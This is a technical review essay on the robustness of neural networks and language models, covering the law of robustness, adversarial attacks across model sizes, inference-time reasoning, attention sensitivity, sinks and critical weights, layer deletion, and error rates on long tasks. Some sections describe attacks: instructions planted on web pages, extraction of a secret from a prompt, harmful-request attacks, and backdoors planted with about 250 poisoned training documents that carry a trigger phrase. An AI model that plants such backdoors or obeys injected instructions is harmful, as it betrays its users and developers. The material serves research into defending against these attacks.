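2. The average of f can't be close to both +1 and −1. For at least one of these labels, the probability that f gives it to a random input is therefore at most about exp(−d/L²). With d = 1,000, this is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for L = 1 but about e⁻¹ for L = 32.
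3. About half the examples have each label, so the probability that f fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
4. For N such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large. Rounding p parameters finely gives a list of functions with log N of about p, up to a logarithmic factor. A fit is therefore unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², which gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

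Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian data, for points spread evenly over a sphere or cube, and for some less regular data. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. Peter extends the theorem to inputs with heavier tails, but proves the same rate only when p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. The theorem assumes a limit on the size of the weights, and Bubeck and Sellke prove that it can fail without this limit in networks with three or more layers. The labels must also contain noise, because otherwise a small, smooth function might fit them exactly.

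### What large models can do and what they do

The law is nearly the best possible. Random points in high dimensions are far apart, so a function can have a separate smooth bump at each training example, whose height is the label. Storing the positions and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 1.001 billion in the example. This function fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of order one, but it is only a lookup table and outputs zero for inputs far from every example, so a smooth function can fit the data and still be useless for prediction.

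The law sets a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, so a larger model may be smoother but doesn't have to be. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which models with fixed random features stayed fragile at every size, while some neural-tangent-kernel models became robust at about nd parameters. Both kinds can have enough parameters, so robustness also depends on the architecture and on how training uses the parameters.

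Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They assumed that the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, and estimated that a robust network needs about 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. They call the comparison highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the right dimension or noise level.

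### How far the law applies to text

Language-model pretraining usually doesn't meet the theorem's main condition, which is a training loss below the noise level. For text, the noise level is the entropy, and large models have little chance to push their loss below it because they see most of their text only once. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law's conclusion doesn't apply if training stops before the model fits the noise. The law is more relevant to fine-tuning, where a model may see a small dataset many times.

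Distance is also harder to interpret for text. A language model's Lipschitz constant would bound how much the output changes relative to a change in the embeddings, but inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the output should then change a lot. It is also unclear whether sequences of embeddings satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption for bounded inputs, but its bound is only of order √(n/p). Without the factor d, the bound in the example falls to about 1 with only a million parameters, so it no longer shows that smoothness requires extra parameters.

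### Changed tasks in the prompt

In-context learning can fail when the tasks in prompts differ from those in training. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study one layer of linear attention on the same kind of regression prompts as Lu and colleagues, with N examples and a hidden task vector β of d entries. An adversary may move the distribution of β by a Wasserstein distance of up to ρ, which is roughly how far a typical task vector moves. Their bound on the worst-case error is

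normal error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N,

where m is the dimension of each attention head. If the term with m dominates, the tolerated shift grows as √m, so heads four times as large tolerate twice the shift.

This growth has a limit because the ρ² term doesn't depend on m. With C₂ = 1/2, N = 16 and an allowed increase in error of 1, that term alone limits the guaranteed ρ to about 2.8, however large the heads are.

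The factor √(d/m) also needs better support. Zhang and colleagues use the result that the best linear-attention model performs ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Their bound on how strongly ridge regression responds to a change of task doesn't contain m. They introduce m through an additional scaling assumption.

In simulations, the tolerated shift grew as m^0.453, close to the predicted exponent of 0.5. The number of extra examples needed to offset a shift grew as ρ², as Zhang and colleagues predicted. However, keeping the last main term of their bound constant would require N to grow as ρ⁴, so the experiments support the ρ² rule better than the bound does.

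The ridge-regression result depends on linear attention and fails for softmax attention, so Zhang and colleagues present their tests on 21 pretrained models as qualitative evidence. They mislabelled some examples in the prompt and recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share rose with size among Qwen2.5 models, from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, it fell from 0.60 at 3 billion parameters to 0.57 at 7 billion.

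These scores are hard to interpret. A model with accuracy below 70% on correct examples scores zero by definition, which explains part of the 0.90 correlation between ordinary accuracy and robustness. A model that stays accurate when most labels are wrong must also be using what it learned in training, so its score isn't purely a measure of in-context learning.

### Attacks on models of different sizes

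*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how often attacks made fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, misclassify text they had previously classified correctly. Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

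A shortage of parameters probably doesn't explain the spam result. Howe and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples, so 6.7 billion parameters exceed nd unless the effective dimension d is above 335,000. The law therefore allows a robust model of this size, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce one.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, improved robustness at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. They were also more robust to attacks moderately different from those used in training, though no model reliably resisted a very different kind.

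Attackers had the advantage at every model size Howe and colleagues studied. When the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but that is an extrapolation from results on classifiers.

The effect of model size also depends on how much computation an attack needs. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters gave Qwen2.5 models strong protection against attacks that need a lot of computation, but almost none against attacks that need little. Averaging over both kinds of attack would hide this difference.

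### More computation at answer time

A model can also spend more computation on each answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini, early OpenAI models that write a chain of thought before answering. When the right behaviour was unambiguous, as in solving a sum or ignoring instructions planted on a web page, longer reasoning made most attacks less successful and often brought their success rate close to zero. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks.

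More reasoning didn't reliably help models resist requests for harmful information, where even people often disagree about whether an answer breaks the rules. Attackers kept finding wordings that the rules didn't clearly cover. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that extra computation helps a model apply rules it has already learned, but doesn't supply missing rules or resolve ambiguous ones.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

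These scores count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning text instead, the trend reversed. For planted instructions, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They explain this with a simple bound. If each token has at least a probability q of revealing something harmful, the probability that L tokens reveal it is at least

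1 − (1 − q)ᴸ.

With q = 0.0001, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on the attack. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, but a planted instruction that the model mentions but doesn't follow may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove all the risk, because some models use external tools while they reason.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation at answer time helps most when a model is already fairly robust and the attacked input resembles its training data. If so, it works best combined with adversarial training and can't replace it.

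### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Attackers can also corrupt the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter and the rest on about 10 or 40. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. Here, the trigger made the model write gibberish.

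250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it provides little evidence against the planted association. Larger models also learn more from each example.

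The number 250 isn't a universal threshold. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the main experiments tested models straight after pretraining. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch language, and one that made fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests. The success of both again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used for many current models, so whether the number of examples needed stays constant at that scale is untested.

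Instruction tuning can also remove more of the effect of poisoned data from larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied planted text that favoured one named entity over another and made up fixed shares of the training data. After pretraining, the effect was roughly the same at all model sizes. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

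### How corrupted data damage ordinary predictions

Corrupted text can also make a model worse at predicting clean text, whereas a successful backdoor leaves most behaviour unchanged. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this damage as the relative increase in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. In their training runs, this increase was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share of the data and a is not a whole number.

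Both C and a rose with model size. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a makes the damage fall faster as ε shrinks. So whether a larger or a smaller model is damaged more can depend on how much of the data is corrupted.

When the loss is smooth, the damage from corrupted data normally grows with the square of the corrupted share. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 1)² on clean data and ½(w − 3)² on corrupted data. Training on a mixture with corrupted share ε leads to w = 1 + 2ε, where the clean loss is 2ε², so halving the corrupted share cuts the clean loss to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that an exponent of 2 is typical whenever the losses are smooth and the clean loss has a well-defined minimum.

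Halder and colleagues obtain other exponents for how damage grows with the corrupted share, using a regression model in which rare, very large examples carry much of the information. The method limits the influence of each example. A high limit preserves more information from the rare examples but lets corrupted ones do more harm. If the probability of an example larger than t is t^(−q), the best compromise gives an exponent of q/(q + 2) when the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension, and 2 − 2/q when there are far more examples than dimensions. For q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so halving the corrupted share reduces the damage by 34% in the first case and 60% in the second. Applying this to language models requires a further hypothesis about the curvature of their loss, which Halder and colleagues support with numerical evidence but don't prove.

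### Consistency across repeats and variants

Models can also fail without being attacked. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. They asked each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, on the strictest score, which is the probability of answering all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers.

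The size of the drop suggests that the best models mostly fail on particular variants instead of making random slips. The five models averaged 96.9% on a single try. If every answer had an independent chance of being wrong, they would get all 16 right only about 60% of the time. If each question were instead always right or always wrong, independently of the other three, the figure would be 88%, which is much closer to the measured score. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from answers that varied between tries.

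Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others, which suggests that a missing ability was not the usual cause. Some variants were harder, though. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

Larger models were generally more consistent, but Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%, ahead of Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 80.5%. More reasoning raised Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Visual errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, so the overall score understates consistency on text. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

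The scores don't estimate everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The 85.8% also can't be compared with the human accuracy of 90.8%, because people answered only one question from each family and didn't answer the variants or repeat the test.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, for example by giving the textbook solution to an altered riddle. Lower sensitivity or a smaller Lipschitz constant wouldn't fix such errors, because a small change in the wording should have changed the answer.

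## How architecture creates or prevents internal failures

A change to one token affects the answer only if the layers pass it on to the output. Attention can magnify the change or average it away, normalisation rescales it, and later layers repeat both steps. Models can therefore fail on long or repetitive inputs, or after very slight damage, even when nobody is attacking them.

### How attention magnifies a change

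Attention can magnify small changes in its inputs even though it outputs a weighted average, because the weights also depend on the inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose three tokens are represented by the numbers 0, 10 and −10, and the queries, keys and values equal the tokens themselves. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its output from 0 to about 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the input.

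1. The query at the first token is 0, so all three scores are 0 and the output there is the plain average, 0.
2. Moving the first token to 0.01 changes the scores to 0.0001, 0.1 and −0.1.
3. The token 10 now gets slightly more weight than −10, and the output is 0.67.

The output moved 67 times as far as the input. With the other tokens at 100 and −100, a tiny change in the input changes the output by about 6,700 times as much, and this factor grows without limit as those tokens move further apart.

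Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which scores each pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between them and uses the same matrix for queries and keys. With L2 attention, the distant tokens in the example score about −100 and get almost no weight, so the change passes through at its original size. The Lipschitz constant of L2 attention is finite for any fixed input length N, but the proven bound grows roughly as √N log N.

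In practice, normalisation limits the size of the vectors that enter attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that, under such a limit, the Lipschitz constant of attention grows at most like √n with the number of tokens n. It can grow this fast when many positions attend to the same token. If all n positions do, moving that token by 1 can move each of the n outputs by 1. The total distance is then √n, or 100 for 10,000 tokens, even though no single output moves further than the token did.

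On book and news extracts of up to 100 tokens, the measured constant grew only like n^(1/4) in BERT, an early language model, and in an untrained GPT-2. In the trained GPT-2 it could grow faster than √n, apparently because the normalised vectors were larger in longer inputs. Normalisation can also magnify tiny differences, as the analysis of parity showed.

### What enforced bounds gain and lose

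The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply in the worst case. A residual layer computes x + F(x), so it can double a change in its input even if F has Lipschitz constant 1. A stack of 24 such layers can multiply the change by almost 17 million.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, replaced the sum x + F(x) with (1 − 1/N)x + F(x)/N for N layers, which can't magnify a change in x if F doesn't. They also removed layer normalisation, divided attention scores by d instead of √d, and capped the largest singular value of the weight matrices after every training step. The table compares the next-token accuracy of models with 145 million parameters.

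| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Tight cap on weights | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Loose cap on weights | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee. It multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, which may never occur together, and the small activations suggest that the true constant is far lower. The caps did keep training stable, since the same architecture diverged without them. Newhouse and colleagues tested attacks only on small image classifiers. Of two classifiers with about 45% accuracy on clean images, the one with a bound of 15 resisted attacks better than the one with a bound of 7,619.

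Newer designs build the Lipschitz bound into the layer. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs layers from gradient flows and studies which functions the resulting transformers can approximate.

The models in DeepSeek's *mHC* (December 2025) carry several parallel residual streams and mix them at every layer. In a model with 27 billion parameters, unconstrained mixing could magnify signals about 3,000-fold over the full depth. *mHC* keeps the mixing weights nonnegative and makes each row and column of the weight matrix sum to about 1, so that mixing mostly averages the streams. This reduced the largest magnification to about 1.6-fold. The constraints apply only to the residual path, so what a layer adds to the streams can still be very sensitive to the layer's input.

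### How attention thins out over long inputs

If one token's score is 10 above all the others, softmax gives it the weight

e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + n − 1).

If one token's attention score is 10 higher than the scores of all the others, which are equal, its softmax weight is 0.96 among 1,000 tokens, 0.5 among about 22,000 and 0.02 among a million. To keep a weight of 0.96 among a million tokens, the lead would have to rise to about 16.9.

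Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this dilution eventually affects every softmax head that attends to the whole input. As in Hahn's theorem, a fixed model's attention scores stay within some range δ at any input length, so no attention weight over n tokens can exceed e^δ/n.

The size of δ determines when this matters. On a 4,000-token piece of code, δ averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google model from 2024, and was 14.8 in the sharpest head. At that length, a head with the average δ can give any one token at most about 7% of its attention. The sharpest head could still give one token 72% of its attention in a context of a million tokens.

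Veličković and colleagues also trained a one-head model to find the largest of up to 16 items and tested it on longer lists. Accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. They then sharpened the softmax, without retraining, whenever attention was too spread out. This raised accuracy to 57.7% at 1,024 items but only to 14.0% at 16,384, partly because the largest item doesn't always get the highest attention score.

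The theorem does not apply when a model multiplies its attention scores by a factor that grows with log n, as in the construction for index lookup, or attends only to a limited number of nearby tokens. But *SSA* (2025) describes how, with sharper attention, a token with a very large vector can receive nearly all the attention even if it is irrelevant. If two tokens score 2 and 1, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Tripling the query vector's length triples both scores, and the weights become 0.95 and 0.05.

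### Inputs that become indistinguishable

Averaging can also erase the difference between two prompts, because a head that counts by averaging needs more precision as the input grows. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the average of one 0 and 100 ones and the average of one 0 and 101 ones already both round to 0.988.

In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for whole transformers. They compared a prompt with a copy in which the last token is repeated. If information about position fades with distance, the final vectors for the two prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. In Gemma 7B, the vectors for two such strings of ones were nearly equal at the model's precision once the strings reached about 50 tokens. Using varied digits delayed the effect, and adding a comma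 after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

The causal mask gives earlier tokens more routes to the last position. With five tokens and three attention layers, information from the first token can take 15 routes, because at each layer it can stay where it is or move to a later position, while information from the last token has only one. Barbero and colleagues show that a sum over a token's routes, each weighted by attention, bounds the final vector's sensitivity to that token, so early tokens have more chances to influence it.

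This fits an experiment on Gemini 1.5, a leading model of 2024. When asked for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in 0, the model began to answer 1 incorrectly once the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the 0 came first and it was asked for the first digit. A hint to check carefully also helped, which shows that the information wasn't always lost. The bound treats attention weights as fixed, but a hint can change them.

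### Tokens that cluster with depth

Repeated averaging can also make the tokens within one prompt alike. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as points on a sphere and depth as time. Each point moves towards the attention-weighted average of all the points. In the simplest version, where the query, key and value matrices leave vectors unchanged, the angle φ between two tokens shrinks at the rate

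2 sin φ / (1 + e^(β(1 − cos φ))),

where β sets how sharp attention is. At β = 10, the rate is 0.24 for tokens 20° apart, but only 0.00009 for tokens 90° apart. Nearby tokens therefore merge quickly, while distant groups hardly move.

When there are many tokens, they usually form a few clusters that last a long time before merging into one. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) calls this intermediate stage metastability and describes it as desirable, because the model could express little with a single cluster. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that tokens also end in one cluster under a causal mask when the value matrix is the identity, but reports that simulations rarely reach that state.

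Geshkovski and colleagues found that token vectors grew more similar through the layers of ALBERT, a trained model that uses the same weights in every layer, as their theory assumes. By the last of its 24 layers, many pairs of vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and the effect was stronger when the model was run for 48 layers. The experiment used one paragraph of text and one model, and the theory leaves out the feed-forward networks, which can move tokens apart.

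Attention alone can also keep tokens apart. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) showed that the value matrix determines the kind of limit the tokens approach. Theorists conjectured that, under a causal mask, tokens would end at one of two opposite points when that matrix has distinct positive eigenvalues. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproved this with a counterexample of two tokens in a plane.

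The value matrix in Yi's example multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3. The first token moves to (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Suppose it is at (1, 0) and the second is at (−0.8, 0.6), giving one third of its attention to the first token and two thirds to itself. The output at the second token is

⅓(8, 0) + ⅔(−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2),

which points in the same direction as the token, so the token stays there. It also returns after a small push. About 38% of random starts ended at such an intermediate point. Yi found a stable arrangement of three clusters too, so collapse depends on the queries and keys as well as the values. If the largest eigenvalue is repeated, however, every arrangement except a single cluster is unstable.

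### Sinks, huge activations and critical weights

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Many heads place most of their weight on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. If this *attention sink* takes 90% of the weight, the other tokens contribute a tenth of their usual amount, so the head has little effect.

In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed how much models depend on sinks. When they kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens in the memory of Llama-2-13B, its perplexity on a long text rose to 5,158. When they instead kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, it was 5.40.

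Sinks occur alongside massive activations, a few values inside the model that can be thousands of times larger than typical ones. These activations appear at fixed coordinates, usually at the first token. After normalisation, they dominate that token's vector and give it nearly the same key in every prompt, which heads can learn to find. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that setting these values to zero destroyed a model's predictions, while replacing them with their averages did almost no harm, so they act as constants that later layers rely on.

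Mengxia Yu and colleagues traced massive activations to individual weights in early feed-forward layers. Removing just one of these weights from Llama-7B raised its perplexity more than a hundredfold and cut its accuracy on multiple-choice questions to about the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other large weights had little effect.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested five models by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, and all five broke down. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. In five other models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect. These models may still have critical weights, because the researchers chose which weights to remove by size alone, without checking which ones produced massive activations.

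Subramanian and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the largest weights. This reduced OLMo-1B's accuracy on science questions from 61% to about 25%, no better than guessing, while training the weights at 4,096 random positions in the same kind of layer raised it to 64%. The rest of the network depends on the critical weights staying almost exactly as they are, so these weights are poorly suited to storing new information.

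Massive activations increase rounding error, as unusually large weights do. If an 8-bit grid covers values from −1,000 to 1,000, its points are about 8 apart, and ordinary activations near 1 round to zero.

### Whether models need sinks

In 2025, Federico Barbero and colleagues argued in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they slow the mixing that makes tokens alike. When they removed the special token at the start of a prompt for Gemma 7B, changing one word affected the other tokens' vectors more widely. Sinks were also more common in larger models, which have more layers and therefore more mixing to control. By their measure, about 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 formed sinks, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version.

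Even if removing the first token harms a model that learned to depend on it, other models may not need such a token. Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba tested an alternative in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). They multiplied each entry of a head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. The model can then switch a head off by setting its gates near 0, without having to direct the head's attention to a particular token.

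The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and massive activations shrank too. The gated models had a lower loss, trained more stably and performed better when the researchers extended their context length. The two papers are compatible because models benefit from being able to switch heads off, and both sinks and gates make this possible. A gate does so without an enormous activation that the whole model depends on.

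### Deleting and swapping layers

Removing a single weight can ruin a language model, but the same model may still work after losing whole layers. Vedang Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in several language models. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. The first and last layers were exceptions, and deleting the first did severe damage.

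Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of consecutive layers from the deeper part of models, then fine-tuned briefly to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap. They could remove up to about half of Llama-2-70B's layers before its accuracy on question-answering tests collapsed. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports that models retrained to represent texts as vectors performed nearly as well with 30–50% of their layers missing. This task may need less depth because it doesn't require writing text.

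Residual connections partly explain this tolerance, because deleting one layer leaves the other layers' corrections in place. Each correction also matters less as their running total grows. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the total after 99 layers has a length of about 10, so the next layer's correction is about a tenth as long as the total.

In most current models, normalisation acts on each layer's input but not on the running total of layer outputs, which can grow so large that deep layers change almost nothing. Wenfang Sun and colleagues named this problem in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025). They slow the growth by multiplying the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, which lowered the loss of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters.

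In the same year, Róbert Csordás and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They found that layers in the second half of these models contributed much less than those in the first, and that skipping one had little effect on what later layers did. The models also didn't use more layers for problems with more steps. When the researchers fitted linear maps from a shallow model's internal vectors to a deeper one's, layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that the deeper model spreads a similar computation over more layers, although in theory it could carry out a longer one.

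### Protection or wasted capacity

Deleting one layer doesn't show whether that layer is a backup or does nothing. If either of two layers can supply the same fact, removing one is harmless, but removing both destroys the answer. If neither layer does anything, removing both is harmless too. Researchers therefore have to remove layers together as well as one at a time.

Question-answering accuracy survived when Gromov and colleagues removed many layers together, which suggests that the models had capacity those tests didn't need. But fine-tuning may have let the remaining layers take over lost functions, and the loss on ordinary text rose, so the removed layers had been helping to predict it. The self-repair seen when researchers switch off a component is better evidence of protection against internal failures because it happens immediately, without retraining, although it often restores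 only part of the lost function.

Changing the architecture also tests whether an unmodified model wastes its deep layers. If it does, a design that makes those layers contribute more should lower the loss. The 1/√ℓ rule and the depth scaling of Dey and colleagues both lowered it, and the depth scaling saved the most computation in their deepest models. When deep layers contribute more, deleting one should do more harm, so a model can become less tolerant of deletion because it has improved.

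*Attention Residuals*, which Moonshot AI published in March 2026, goes further by replacing the fixed running total with a weighted sum. Each layer uses softmax attention to weight the outputs of earlier layers, or of blocks of layers. This design reached the same loss as an ordinary model trained with about 1.25 times as much computation, and layers at different depths contributed more evenly. This supports the view that standard models waste some of their depth.

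It does not show how much of the remaining redundancy is protective. Researchers could test this directly by training both designs to the same loss, then deleting layers singly and in groups and adding the same relative noise to each model's weights. If the standard model withstood this damage better, its spare layers would be providing some protection. If the two did equally well, the spare layers would mainly be wasteful.

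## Errors in long outputs and the limits of reliability

Even an undamaged model makes occasional mistakes, and a long output gives it many chances to make one. In the simplest model of this, every step fails independently with the same probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing L steps is then

(1 − ε)ᴸ ≈ e^(−εL).

If each step fails independently with probability ε = 0.001, a model has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error and a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000. To complete 1,000 steps without an error 90% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.0001 per step.

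### Why the simple model breaks down

The calculation assumes that nobody repairs an error. If the model or an outside test catches and fixes 90% of errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.0001, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

It also assumes that all steps are equally hard. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step task fails half the time and each of the others fails 0.05% of the time. The average error rate is still 0.001, but the chance of success is 30%. Removing the hard step would double the chance of success to 61%, while removing any other step would barely change it. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

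METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success rate from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success.

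In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure per minute of human time. This gives the exponential curve above and predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, so success falls more gradually than an exponential.

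Some analysts concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the risk is constant within each task but varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution. The average success rate at length t is then

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is exactly h/4, within METR's range, although the risk never falls during any task. The long tasks that agents complete are mostly the easy ones.

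Repeated runs give more information about how the risk changes during a task. In this example, two runs of a task of length h both succeed with probability S(2h), or 33%. If the risk instead rose in proportion to the time spent, the same curve would imply 41%. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of falling risk. In the main analysis of the newer dataset, nine of ten leading models showed signs of rising risk, but none did when the analysis included only tasks with measured human times. METR (2026) had such times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

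The analysis of repeated runs also assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when it continued to step 48. Most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

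When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to about the rate for a short task. Checking an intermediate result can therefore help, although the experiment covered only two small open models and one artificial task.

### A ceiling set by missing information

Some errors remain however carefully a model works, because the prompt doesn't determine the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's *reliability ceiling* as

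R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y),

where X is the prompt and Y is the target output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the prompt, and the mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which the prompt reduces it. A model learns about Y only through X, so its output can't contain more information about Y than the prompt does. This holds for every architecture and model size.

Suppose a customer reports a missing parcel, and the model must decide whether they want a refund or a replacement. The two are equally common, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If the wording points to the right choice 90% of the time, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, and the ceiling is 0.531.

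Majumdar divides the missing part, 1 − R*, into missing context and real ambiguity. If the customer's past orders raise the best possible accuracy to 98%, the uncertainty falls to 0.141 bits, so the missing context accounted for 0.328 bits. No further document can remove the remaining 0.141 bits if they reflect customers who have no settled preference.

The ceiling differs from the highest possible accuracy, as the following cases show.

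| Information available | Ceiling | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that is right 90% of the time | 0.53 | 90% |
| Wording and past orders | 0.86 | 98% |
| Uninformative wording, but 99% of customers want refunds | 0 | 99% |

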